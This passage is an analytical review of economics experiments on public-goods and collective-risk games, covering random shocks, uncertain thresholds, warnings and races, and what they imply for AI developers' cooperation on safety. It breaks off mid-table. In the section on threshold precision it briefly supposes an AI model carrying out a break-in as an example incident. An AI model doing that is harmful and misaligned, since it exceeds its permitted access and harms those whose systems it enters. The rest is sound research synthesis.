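Krendelsberger, Alpizar and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change, collective shocks, and intra-community cooperation*, ran a public-goods game with 424 people in rural Senegal. Of these, 194 lived in a farming area and 230 in an area of pastoralists, people who live mainly from herds they move between seasonal pastures. They played in anonymous pairs in which each player had 5,000 CFA francs, and each franc put into a shared pot returned 0.75 francs to each player.

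Everyone first played one ordinary round, then four rounds with random losses, each with a new partner. In sessions with individual shocks, the experimenters flipped a coin for each player, and tails wiped out both what that player had kept and what they had given. In sessions with collective shocks, a single flip applied to both players in the pair. The table shows how this affects two players who keep everything or give everything.

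| Shock | Who is hit | Both keep everything | Both give everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Neither (25%) | 5,000 each | 7,500 each |
| Individual | One player (50%) | 0 for that player, 5,000 for the other | 3,750 each |
| Individual | Both (25%) | 0 each | 0 each |
| Collective | Neither (50%) | 5,000 each | 7,500 each |
| Collective | Both (50%) | 0 each | 0 each |

Under both kinds of shock, the average payoff is 2,500 francs if both players keep everything and 3,750 if both give everything. But under individual shocks, giving also works as insurance, because it cuts each player's chance of ending with nothing from 50% to 25%. Under collective shocks, that chance is 50% whatever the players do.

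Among pastoralists, average contributions rose from 53.8% of the endowment in the ordinary round to 57.2% under individual shocks (p = 0.002), but fell from 56.1% to 53.7% under collective shocks (p = 0.027). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the shocks had no effect. Farmers' contributions barely changed. They rose from 51.6% to 52.2% under individual shocks and fell from 42.5% to 42.1% under collective ones, and neither change was statistically significant. The largest of all these changes was only 170 francs out of 5,000.

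No group played all five rounds without shocks, so part of the fall under collective shocks could be the usual decline in these games. The comparison between the two kinds of shock is more reliable because the researchers assigned them to sessions by coin flip. Among pastoralists, the gap between the two was 5.7 percentage points.

The difference between pastoralists and farmers is less certain. By chance, the farmers in the two kinds of session already differed by nine points in the ordinary round. The gap between individual and collective shocks is about five points for both farmers and pastoralists in a regression that adjusts for each player's contribution in that round, age, attitude to risk and other traits.

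### Insurance as an explanation

Krendelsberger and colleagues attribute the rise under individual shocks to risk-sharing, in which people help whoever has bad luck and expect similar help in return. They attribute the fall under collective shocks to risk aversion, because a loss that hits everyone at once feels larger.

The risk-sharing part of this explanation works only if players are somewhat generous. A player hit by a shock also loses their own contribution, so giving can protect only the partner. Because partners changed every round, nobody could repay a particular person's help. A purely selfish player would therefore give nothing. Someone who cares about the partner has more reason to give under individual shocks, because the money may reach a person who has just lost everything, whereas under collective shocks it arrives only when the partner is doing well anyway.

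Risk aversion is a weaker explanation for the fall. The collective shock wiped out both accounts, so a cautious player could not protect money by keeping it. Risk-averse participants gave less than others, but they also gave less in the ordinary round, which had no shock.

Krendelsberger and colleagues had expected farmers to respond more than pastoralists to individual shocks, because a more varied farming area offers more ways to share risk. After finding the opposite, they suggested that pastoralists depend more on their neighbours because markets are far away, whereas farmers can store grain or find other work. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

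*Increased cooperation in stochastic social dilemmas* (Vesely and Wengström, 2025) directly tests the insurance idea. In Vienna in 2016, 160 people played in fixed groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round and a marginal per capita return of 0.5. They played ten rounds, then a surprise ten more. Some groups played the ordinary game. In the others, each round had a 75% chance of paying nothing and a 25% chance of paying four times the usual amount, on both kept and given tokens, so the average return was unchanged. In some of these groups, the experimenters made a separate draw for each player, which allowed players to insure one another. In the rest, one draw applied to the whole group, which made insurance impossible.

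Both kinds of risk raised contributions, though insurance would explain an increase only in the groups with separate draws. Over all 20 rounds, players with separate draws gave about 3.2 tokens more per round than players without risk, and players with a shared draw gave about 2.8 tokens more. The difference between the two kinds of risk was not significant.

Both kinds of group that faced risk began by giving about as much as the ordinary groups. Giving then fell by roughly 0.8 of a token per round in the ordinary groups but hardly at all in the groups that faced risk. After the restart, contributions stayed nearly level only in the groups with separate draws. Under shared risk, they fell at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that in the ordinary groups. Vesely and Wengström suggest that players may need many rounds to learn when insurance is possible.

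The researchers looked for other explanations in players' expectations, social norms, attitudes to risk and understanding of the game, and found none that fitted. One remaining possibility is that people learn more slowly when most rounds pay nothing whatever they do, so free riders take longer to notice that free riding earns them more. If so, the result has little to do with solidarity. The study also had only 40 groups, too few to detect small effects.

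Earlier evidence gives the insurance idea only limited support. Krendelsberger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cárdenas and colleagues in four farming communities in Asia and Latin America, in which private risk raised contributions and collective risk lowered them. However, Vesely and Wengström point out that the risk in that study affected either the private account or the shared pot, but not both. Players could therefore have moved money to the safe account to protect it, without being any more or less cooperative.

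### A small chance of a severe loss

A third experiment is relevant because AI incidents with very large costs may be rare. Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,280 Americans online for *Cooperation is unaffected by the threat of severe adverse events* and put them in groups of 40. Each person played once and could give up to 20 of their 60 points to the group. Every point given returned 0.05 points to each member (the marginal per capita return), so a player who gave 20 points got one back from their own contribution.

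A quarter of the players faced no risk. The others each had a 2.5% chance of losing 40 points, two thirds of their endowment. In some groups, each player's loss was independent of the others'. In other groups, the loss would hit either everyone or nobody. In the remaining groups, it was certain to hit exactly one of the group's 40 members.

Players who faced no risk gave 11.8 points on average, or 59% of the maximum. Averages in the other conditions were slightly higher, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Players' guesses about what others would give were also about the same in every condition. The experiment had 320 people in each condition and was designed to detect a difference of about 1.8 points, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible.

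The small stakes limit what we can infer from this. A loss of 40 points was worth 80 pence, and the average expected loss was one point. Players also made their only decision before anyone knew who would suffer the loss, so the experiment doesn't show how people cooperate after a disaster, which Bilancini and colleagues recommend studying.

The result is nevertheless consistent with the one from Vienna, where risk made no difference in the first round either. Risk may affect cooperation only when people play repeatedly and see what happens. Even then the effect is not reliable. *Cooperation under risk and ambiguity* compared games with and without natural uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that does not come from other players, and found no significant effect on one-time or repeated contributions. It concludes that people's uncertainty about one another matters more.

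Results also differ on whether shared or separate risk is better for cooperation. Bilancini and colleagues describe a study by Corazzini and Sugden (2011) in which players had a 67% chance of losing everything they earned in a round. Contributions were higher when a single draw applied to the whole group than when each player faced a separate draw, the reverse of the pattern in Senegal. In a third version, one member of the group kept their earnings and all the others lost theirs, and contributions were about as low as with separate draws.

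### How people respond once they have been hit

Players in repeated games can also react to past losses. In Vienna, players who each had their own draw gave 0.9 of a token less in the round after a bad one. Giving did not change significantly after a bad draw that hit the whole group. In Senegal, players gave 1.8 percentage points less in the round after a shock, although this estimate combines individual and collective shocks and is significant only at the 10% level.

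These effects are small, and Vesely and Wengström treat theirs as exploratory, partly because Corazzini and Sugden found no such difference between shared and separate losses. But the results suggest that people sometimes give more when they know that any one of them may suffer an individual loss, and that a person who has just suffered one gives a little less.

### How a loss can go on reducing cooperation

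In the experiments above, players received a new endowment every round, so a bad round did not leave them poorer in the next. Companies don't have their funds renewed like this. *Dynamic Public Goods*, an experiment with 160 people at the University of Erfurt, gave some players an endowment only once. They started with 20 units each, in groups of four, and whatever they earned in one round was all they had for the next. Each unit a player contributed to the shared pot returned 0.35 units to every member of the group.

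If all the players in this game gave everything each round, each player's money would grow by 40% a round, from 20 units to more than 16,000 after 20 rounds. But a player who cooperates alone soon loses most of their money. If one member always gives everything and the other three always keep everything, the giver's money falls from 20 units to 7 after one round and about 2.5 after two, while each of the others has 27 and then about 29.5.

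Contributions fell much faster in this game than in comparison games with assigned endowments. One of these gave each player the sequence of endowments that somebody in the main game had earned, so players had the same money but hadn't caused the gains and losses. But players in the main game behaved only slightly differently from those in the comparison games. Contributions collapsed mostly because the cooperative players ran out of money.

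The losses in Erfurt came from free riding, not accidents. But an accidental loss could have a similar effect if it hit the people who contribute most, because the pot would shrink even if everyone stayed as willing to give. For a loss to help cooperation in this way, it would have to fall mainly on free riders. Sanctions can prevent the decline. Gürerk and colleagues ran a similar game in which players could punish one another, and contributions stayed steady as a share of endowments, although the cost of punishing used up most of the gain.

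A sudden loss also makes a group more unequal if it hits only some members, and the effects of inequality can persist after the inequality ends. Ramalingam and Stoddard (2020) studied this in *Old habits die hard* with 136 students in fixed groups of four. In some groups, everyone received 50 tokens per round. In others, two members received 20 tokens and two received 80. After 20 rounds, everyone in some of the unequal groups received 50 tokens per round for another 20 rounds.

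| Group | Average total contribution, rounds 1–20 | Average total contribution, rounds 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | 108 | 78 |
| Always unequal | 53 | 45 |
| Unequal, then equal | 49 | 44 |

Each group had 200 tokens per round throughout. Making the unequal groups equal did not raise their contributions, which remained about 34 tokens below those of groups that had always been equal (p = 0.01). The formerly rich members cut their contributions from 16.5 tokens to 10.2. The formerly poor raised theirs from 8.0 to 11.8, but this was a much smaller share of their endowment than before. In other groups, the experimenters gave the poor more tokens without taking any from the rich, which also did not raise contributions above those of always-equal groups.

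Ramalingam and Stoddard conclude that the experience of inequality keeps groups at a low level of cooperation. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of having experienced inequality from the effect of having experienced low contributions. The same four people stayed together and had already seen little giving for 20 rounds, so conditional cooperators would have reason to expect little giving to continue. The experimenters also assigned the inequality at random from the start, so it did not come from a loss. The result does suggest that compensating whoever lost money may not be enough to restore cooperation if a group has become used to giving little in the meantime.

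### Pandemics, floods and droughts

Real disasters have far higher stakes than these games, but researchers cannot assign them at random. *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (Mellacher, 2020) makes a rough comparison of cooperation before and after the pandemic began, using a simple public-goods game that students in a public finance course at an Austrian university had already been playing. Each student could keep one participation point, which counted towards the final grade, or invest it to earn a fraction of a point for everyone who took part.

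In the two courses of 2019, 67% and 76% of students invested their point. In late March 2020, just after the first lockdown began, 71% of 28 students did. In late October, shortly before the second lockdown, 43% of 14 students did. The p-value for the decline was 0.053 in the raw data and between 0.036 and 0.040 after Mellacher removed students whose choices might have been biased, including two who changed their answer after the teaching software told them that not investing was correct.

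This is thin evidence of a delayed decline. Different students took part each time, and four more contributors in October would have brought the share back to 71%. Mellacher's two main explanations are that the long crisis may have made people more selfish, and that people may have come to expect less of others after appeals to individual responsibility failed to control the virus. The second fits what we know about conditional cooperators. Mellacher also cites an Italian experiment from April 2020, in which people who reported a longer lockdown cooperated less, and an online survey that found self-reported cooperation already falling between early March and early April. These results make the timing of any decline uncertain.

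Findings on floods are more mixed. *Natural Disasters, Preferences, and Behaviors* (Chantarat, Oum and colleagues, 2019) surveyed rice-farming households in Cambodia about the severe flood of 2011. Flood victims were more altruistic and risk-averse than other households and expected more floods, but they had less trust in their friends and in local governments. *Floods and Farmers* (Chantarat, Lertamphainont and Samphantharak), a similar study in Thailand, also found greater altruism and risk aversion among flood victims, as well as higher expectations of severe floods. Flood victims were more patient than other households in Cambodia but less patient in Thailand.

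More altruism need not lead to more cooperation. Someone who wants to help others may still give little to a shared pot if they don't trust the others to contribute. Greater caution could also reduce giving. *Cooperation under social and strategic uncertainty* (Schuch, Dirks and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in 21 Cambodian villages, in which social capital (roughly, trust and participation in the community) and attitudes to risk helped explain how much people gave in a linear public-goods game. Krendelsberger and colleagues report that the more risk-averse villagers gave less.

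*On the Determinants of Risk and Pro-Social Preferences* (Dirks, 2019), a master's thesis from the same fieldwork, looked at disasters directly. In the experiment, 303 people chose how much to contribute for each amount a partner might give. Dirks sorted them into types based on these choices, then compared the types with people's memories of the previous year. Of those who answered the survey, 45% remembered a natural disaster, most often a drought, and 57% remembered a sudden drop in income.

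In Dirks's analysis of 217 people, those who remembered a disaster were less likely to be either steady high contributors or steady low contributors. In both cases, their odds of being in that group rather than a leftover group with no clear pattern were about a fifth of the odds for people without such a memory. People who remembered a drop in income were less likely to be conditional cooperators. These results are correlations based on what people recalled, and villages that suffer droughts may differ in other ways. The results do not show that disasters made people more or less cooperative overall.

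The severity of the disaster may explain some of the disagreement. Krendelsberger and colleagues cite work by Castillo and colleagues suggesting that minor shocks can help cooperation while extreme ones undermine it. They also list studies that found cooperation improved after natural disasters and others that found it worsened.

Large shocks can affect people's outlook for years. Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2025), in *Aggregate Shocks and the Formation of Preferences and Beliefs*, review research on shocks such as recessions, wars, pandemics and natural disasters. They conclude that these affect political preferences, attitudes to risk and trust in institutions, with stronger and more lasting effects on people who live through them as young adults. The direction of the effects is less predictable for non-economic shocks, where it depends on the context. How natural disasters change beliefs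 remains unsettled, according to a summary in UCLA Anderson Review, a publication of Giuliano's business school. A lasting change in outlook need not produce a lasting rise in contributions, and none of these studies has established such a rise.

### What carries over to AI developers

An incident at one AI laboratory resembles an individual shock, because most of the immediate loss falls on one company. A government crackdown that suspends the training of all advanced models would be closer to a collective shock. If developers behaved like the Senegalese pastoralists, the risk of separate incidents would make them slightly more willing to pool resources, and the risk of a crackdown would make them slightly less willing.

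This seems unlikely among AI developers. The pastoralists' response to individual shocks makes sense among neighbours who may need each other's help, but developers do not normally cover one another's losses. They rely on investors, cash reserves and commercial insurance, and they may gain customers when a rival suffers a loss. Their position is closer to the version of Corazzini and Sugden's game in which one player wins and the rest lose. Players gave no more in that version than they did with separate draws. The insurance motive would matter more if developers set up a mutual fund to pay for the damage from incidents.

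The losses in these games also differ from AI incidents in that a coin flip causes them, so players learn nothing from a loss about the player who suffered it or about their own situation. An AI incident may show that a company was careless, which would lower its rivals' expectations of it, and the rivals may also learn something about their own systems.

The Erfurt result probably transfers better, because companies carry their losses forward. If an incident is expensive for a developer that funds a large part of the industry's shared safety work, total spending on that work could fall even if every company becomes more concerned about safety. The total may hardly change if the loss falls on a developer that contributes little.

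The most important difference is that contributing to the shared pot in these games seldom prevents the next loss. Giving more could not make a Senegalese player's coin land on heads or reduce the online players' 2.5% risk. Developers pay for safety work largely because they hope it will make further incidents less likely. An experiment by Zhang (2019), summarised by Bilancini and colleagues, comes closer to this. Players risked losing all their earnings from a round, but the risk was lower when those earnings were higher, so successful cooperation also gave some protection. Over 20 rounds, people contributed more when the whole group faced the risk together than when each player faced it alone.

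## Experiments in which players are warned of a coming loss

In the collective-risk game, unlike in most of the games with random losses, a group that gives enough avoids the loss altogether. Players know about the danger while they can still act.

### A loss that the group can prevent

The game comes from *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008). Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, which pays nothing back. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep the money they have left. If it holds less, they lose that money with a known probability *p*.

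An equal share of the target is €20 per player. If five players pay their share and the sixth does too, the sixth keeps €20 for certain. If the sixth pays nothing, the group misses the target and the sixth ends with €40 × (1 − *p*) on average. Paying is therefore worthwhile when *p* is above 0.5, provided the others pay too. If the others give nothing, paying is pointless at any *p*, because one player's €40 cannot meet the €120 target. So at a high *p* this is a coordination game, like the AI race of Abraham and colleagues when the shared harm is large.

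The table shows the results, which Cloos and Greiff (2021) summarise in *Combating climate change*.

| Probability of loss if the target is missed | Average payoff if nobody gives | Average group total | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €73.0 | 0 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €92.2 | 1 of 10 |
| 90% | €4 | €118.2 | 5 of 10 |

People gave more when the danger was greater, which is better evidence that they respond to risk than any result from the games with random losses. In one of those games, for example, Bilancini and colleagues found no significant effect from a threatened loss that contributions could not prevent. But when players were warned of a 90% chance of loss, half of the groups still missed the target, although each player could expect €20 from success and only €4 if everyone gave nothing. The average total at that level was less than €2 short of the target,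 so some groups must have given a lot and then probably lost the rest.

Early contributions predicted the outcome poorly. In all three conditions, nearly everyone gave the fair share of €2 in the first round. Giving then declined, especially in the two lower-risk conditions. A developer's first response to an incident may be an equally poor predictor of what it does later.

The timing of the benefit may also matter. Cloos and Greiff describe a version by Jacquet and colleagues in which groups that reached the target earned an extra €45 per player. When the money was paid after one day, 7 of 10 groups succeeded, compared with 4 of 11 when it was paid after a week. None of 11 groups succeeded when the money was spent on planting oak trees instead. With so few groups, the difference between a day and a week could easily be chance. The oak tree result is clearer, but it combines a long delay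 with a benefit that goes mostly to other people. Work to prevent a distant AI catastrophe has both features.

### Why players need to know where the danger begins

Unlike players in the basic game, who know exactly how much they have to give, AI developers do not know how much safety work is enough or how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation.

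The 400 students played in groups of ten at the University of Magdeburg. Each had a reserve of €20 and another €11 to buy chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

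Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each. If the tenth player buys 14, they save 95 cents (a chip costs €1 and pays back 5 cents), but the group falls one chip short and they lose €15. The tenth player is therefore better off buying 15.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who buys it. Since the chip costs that player 95 cents, buying it loses money on average. The group still gains, because the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together (€1.50 in protection and 50 cents in returns). Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

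| What the players did not know | Average proposed target | Average chips bought | Disaster avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: threshold 150, loss €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups |
| Size of the loss (€10–20) | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 groups |
| Location of the threshold (100–200) | 166 | 77 | Certain disaster for 9 groups, 93% chance for the other |
| Both | 167 | 80 | Certain disaster for 7 groups, 80–91% chance for the other 3 |

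Cooperation broke down when players did not know the threshold at which the disaster would begin, but uncertainty about how bad it would be did no harm. Nearly all players who knew the threshold (98%) gave at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged. Groups that did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others and then bought about half as many chips. In a questionnaire after the game, players said they had used their proposals to encourage others to give. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore made public statements more ambitious but reduced pooled money, which are two of the five levels of cooperation.

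### How precise the information has to be

The same arithmetic gives a dividing line. If *X* is the loss, *c* the cost of an expensive chip and *b* its return to the buyer, it pays each player to do their part when

$$\text{width of the uncertain range} \le \frac{X}{c-b} = \frac{15}{1-0.05} \approx 15.8 \text{ chips}.$$

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared five ranges with the same midpoint, using 100 students for each.

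| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the 145–155 condition that were not certain to escape still had at least a 30% chance. At 140–160, disaster was certain for every group. (The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those from 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same sessions and are not a replication.)

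Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 chips removed four fifths of the uncertainty but saved no players from the loss. Narrowing it by another ten chips produced most of the improvement. An incident may therefore do little for cooperation if it convinces developers that AI is dangerous without showing at what point it becomes so. For example, a break-in by an AI model shows that present systems can cause harm, but not how much more capable a model would have to be before nobody could contain the damage.

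This conclusion depends on the size of the loss, which both experiments kept at an average of €15. Under the formula, the range can be wider when the loss is larger. With a loss of €150, the dividing line would be about 158 chips, and even the range of 100–200 would be narrow enough in theory. Developers who believe that a catastrophe would destroy their company might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. But a company that considers only its own interests cannot lose more than it is worth, no matter how many other people the disaster harms, and holding back at the frontier is also very costly.

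AI may also have no sharp threshold. If the danger grows smoothly with capability, each bit of restraint lowers the risk slightly, and a developer faces much the same temptation as a player who doesn't know where the threshold is. Real uncertainty is also harder to handle than a range with known odds. Cloos and Greiff quote a review by Dannenberg and Tavoni, which concludes that ambiguity about a threshold, where players don't know the odds, hinders cooperation even more than uncertainty with known odds.

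Even so, an uncertain threshold may be better than none. In another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, players facing an uncertain threshold contributed more than players facing only gradual damage, though not enough to be safe.

### A warning in the middle of the game

Players in those experiments knew the range from the start and made one decision, whereas an incident usually comes after developers have settled into a pattern. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) tested a warning of this kind with 240 people at the University of Western Australia.

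Groups of six played the ten-round game, this time starting with 40 Australian dollars each and losing 90% of what they had left if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from $0 to $240. At the start of round 6, two thirds of these uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower. It was now $84–156 for half of them (a wide warning) and $108–132 for the other half (a narrow warning). Players made non-binding proposals and pledges before rounds 1 and 6.

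| Condition | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known to be $120 | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.4 | 42% |
| Wide warning: $84–156 from round 6 | $109.4 | 38% |
| Narrow warning: $108–132 from round 6 | $124.2 | 61% |

After the narrow warning, contributions rose sharply in round 6 and then gradually fell. Over the last five rounds, they were significantly higher than in groups without a warning (p = 0.002). The wide warning had no significant effect on contributions (p = 0.22), although it seems to have kept them from declining.

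The benefit in safety is less certain, because the rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Hurlstone and colleagues concede that having only ten groups in each condition gave them limited power to detect an effect of this size. The slight fall after the wide warning was not significant either, but it is easy to explain. That warning ruled out the low thresholds that a group could have met by luck, so a group had to raise its total to about $114 just to keep its 42% chance.

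Hurlstone and colleagues also calculate how much groups would contribute if players cared only about their own expected payoff. The total is about $11 with no warning, $99 with the wide range and $125 with the narrow one. Real groups contributed $101 without a warning, so only the narrow warning gave players a selfish reason to contribute more than they roughly already did. This may be why only the narrow warning worked. It also suggests that a moderately informative incident could change developers' incentives without visibly changing their behaviour.

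After the narrow warning, groups could remove all risk by giving a total of $132, or $22 per player, only $2 more than an equal share of the expected threshold. Two of the ten groups gave that much. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, and accepted roughly even odds of disaster.

The narrow warning helped less than a narrow range had helped in Magdeburg, where Hurlstone and colleagues calculated that the average chance of avoiding the loss was about 75% when the range was 145–155 and close to zero when it was 100–200. One possible reason is that the warning came as a surprise halfway through the game. Another is that the warning was less precise, since $108–132 extends 10% on either side of its midpoint and 145–155 only about 3%. These percentages do not give a general rule, because how precise a warning must be depends on the size of the loss and the cost of preventing it,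 which differ between the two games and would differ again for AI.

A deadline during the game can also help groups reach their target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which some groups had to meet an intermediate target by the halfway point. Contributions rose towards the deadline, dropped sharply after it and then rose again, and slightly more groups reached the final target than without the deadline. Developers might similarly cut safety investment after addressing one urgent problem if they treated it as the whole danger.

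### Public and private signals

In the experiments above, everyone in a group received the same information, but after some AI incidents, one developer knows much more than its rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a public event can help because each firm knows that the other has seen it too. Experiments only partly support the idea that public signals help.

Fischbacher, Güth and Levati (2011), in *Crossing the Point of No Return*, used groups of four, with 10 points per player and a marginal per capita return of 0.4. Each player received a signal between 3 and 8, and the sum of the four signals was the point of no return. If the group contributed less than that, everyone's earnings fell, by 9% in some groups and by 50% in others. Under common signals, all four players had the same number and knew the point of no return, while under private signals each player saw only their own number.

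With a common signal of 8, the threshold is 32. If all four players contribute 8, each earns 10 − 8 + 0.4 × 32 = 14.8. A player who gives nothing while the others give 8 has 10 + 0.4 × 24 = 19.6 before the penalty. A 50% penalty reduces this to 9.8, so contributing is better for that player. A 9% penalty leaves about 17.8, so free riding is better for that player, even though it pushes the whole group past the point of no return.

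Fischbacher and colleagues found that many of the 384 participants were unwilling to give what the group needed, particularly when signals were private. Groups could still have met the threshold even with private signals if each player had given the amount of their own signal. But a player with a high signal may suspect that others have lower ones and resent giving more than they do.

But public signals can also discourage people. Güth, Levati and Soraperra (2015) studied a very similar game in *Common and private signals in public goods games*. High signals, which mean that the group has to give a lot to be safe, lowered contributions and made success less likely when the signals were common, but not when they were private. When everyone can see a high signal, each player may doubt that the others will give enough. A public incident could thus make it easier for AI developers to agree that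 there is a problem, but if it showed that a solution would be very expensive, it could also persuade each of them that the others won't pay.

Developers could share what they privately know, but they may have reasons to mislead one another. Cox and Stoddard (2018) studied this problem in groups of three in *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*. Each player saw a private clue about whether the return from contributing was high or low and could then send the others a message. The group gains if everyone is truthful, but an individual benefits from exaggerating the return so that the others give more. For the same reason, developers may distrust a rival's warning about a danger.

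### When players' own conduct raises the danger

In a race, developers create the danger themselves. *Externalities in appropriation* (Blanco, Haller and Walker, 2017) reports an experiment with this feature, in which 111 students in Innsbruck could take tokens from a common fund. Each group of four began with 100 tokens, and each member could take up to 25. A token was worth 1 unit to a player who took it and half a unit to each of the four members if it stayed. Every token taken added one percentage point to the chance that the group would lose part of what remained. The share at risk was 10%, 50% or 90%, and a comparison game had no such risk.

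From the payoff formula, the net gain to a player from taking one more token is

$$0.5 - 0.005\,L\,(100 - 2Z),$$

where *L* is the share at risk and *Z* the total number of tokens that the group takes.

| Share of the fund at risk | Net gain from one more token if the group takes 20 | Net gain if the group takes 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
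| 90% | 0.23 | 0.77 |

The gain from taking tokens is always positive, so a selfish player takes the full 25 in every case. A greater danger shrinks that gain when others show restraint but increases it when they do not. If the rest of the group is going to take nearly everything, the fund will probably be lost anyway, so tokens left in it are worth little.

In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, players took less on average when the possible loss was larger, but those who expected their group to take a lot took more. The players made single decisions without feedback, so they were acting only on their guesses about one another. The result suggests that the same warning can make trusting AI developers more careful and suspicious ones more reckless. This experimental finding parallels Tan's argument that a player who assumes the rival will accelerate gains nothing by waiting.

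A chance to do something useful together may reduce this kind of overuse. In an experiment in *Promoting cooperation in resource dilemmas* (Botelho, Dinar and colleagues, 2015), five players asked for shares of a resource whose size was equally likely to be anything from 250 to 750 tokens. If they asked for more than there was, they all got nothing. Otherwise, they could put some of their earnings into a public good. In theory, if each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to every player, selfish players would ask for 125 each and the resource would survive only a quarter of the time. If it returned 1.5 tokens, they would ask for 75 each and the resource would survive three quarters of the time, because contributors would then gain from their own contributions as well as from everyone else's. Botelho and colleagues conclude that the chance to contribute can significantly reduce over-taking.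 A joint safety project might likewise give developers a reason to want one another to show restraint, as long as each of them gained enough from it.

Cloos and Greiff let some groups in a collective-risk game take money out of the shared account as well as put it in, so players could undo what others had contributed. The 360 participants played in groups of six. The computer made the contributions in the first ten rounds, and the players decided in the last ten. A group that missed the target lost a fixed share of its members' reserves.

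| Type of group | Reached the target when players could only give | Reached the target when players could also take |
|---|---|---|
| Equal funds | 88% (loss of 55%) | 73% (loss of 80%) |
| Unequal funds, smaller loss | 73% (loss of 55%) | 50% (loss of 80%) |
| Unequal funds, larger loss | 90% (loss of 70%) | 90% (loss of 95%) |

None of the differences between giving and taking was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that taking is harmless because each condition had only 8 to 11 groups. Cloos and Greiff also set the losses higher where players could take, to keep the payoff from complete selfishness the same, and the larger loss may have hidden some of the damage from taking.

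Cooperation can fail late. With one round left, one group had 475 of the 480 units it needed. Two members then took out 3 units each, the other four put in 7 between them, and the group missed the target by 4. In four other groups, the target was out of reach before the last round, and 22 of their 24 members took out the maximum. If developers came to believe that a catastrophe was unavoidable, a further warning could likewise lead them to put their own gain ahead of safety.

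### False alarms and near misses

All the warnings in these experiments were true. In the Australian game, for instance, the threshold always lay within the range the experimenters announced. AI developers will also face false warnings, and Barrett and Dannenberg caution that signals prone to false alarms and missed dangers may not reduce uncertainty enough to change behaviour.

Their own game shows how much players must trust a warning before it pays to act on it. Suppose players first think that the threshold is anywhere from 100 to 200, and then hear that it is between 145 and 155. If they fully believe this, one more chip is worth €1.50 in protection to its buyer, well above its net cost of 95 cents. If they give the warning only a 50% chance of being right, and otherwise keep to the old range, the chip is worth about 83 cents and free riding pays again. Buying the chip pays only if they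 think the warning is at least 59% likely to be right. A few false alarms could therefore matter a great deal if they pushed trust below that level, but otherwise very little. None of the experiments above varies how reliable a warning is or gives the same group several in a row, so they cannot show how quickly people stop acting on warnings.

The evidence on near misses has a similar gap. All ten of Milinski and colleagues' groups in the 10% condition fell short of the target, and each player still had a 90% chance of keeping their money. But the game ended there, so nobody had to decide how much to give after a near miss. A near miss also couldn't teach these players anything about the odds, which they already knew.

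Developers do not know the probability of loss, so a lucky escape could make them less likely to cooperate. Suppose a player thinks the probability is either 10% or 90%, with equal likelihood. The average is 50%, just high enough to make contributing an equal share of the target worthwhile. If the group then falls short of the target and survives, the player should conclude that 10% is probably right. The average falls to 18%, and contributing is no longer worthwhile. A near miss would have the opposite effect if it revealed a danger that nobody had considered. To find out which effect is stronger, experimenters would need to let groups that fall short and survive play again without telling them the true risk.

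## Experiments in which players compete

In the games described so far, the experimenters paid players for what they earned, regardless of rank. AI developers, however, benefit from being ahead of their rivals. A developer that pays for shared safety work helps those rivals and gives up resources it could have used to take the lead, so these games may overstate how strongly developers would respond to a danger.

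### A simplified AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

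Unsafe play was risky only for a player who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and players knew which. At a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The loser always kept their round payments. The table gives expected earnings in a race of nine rounds (the average length) for players who never change their choice, followed by what real players did.

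| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 each | 27.2 each | 6.8 each |
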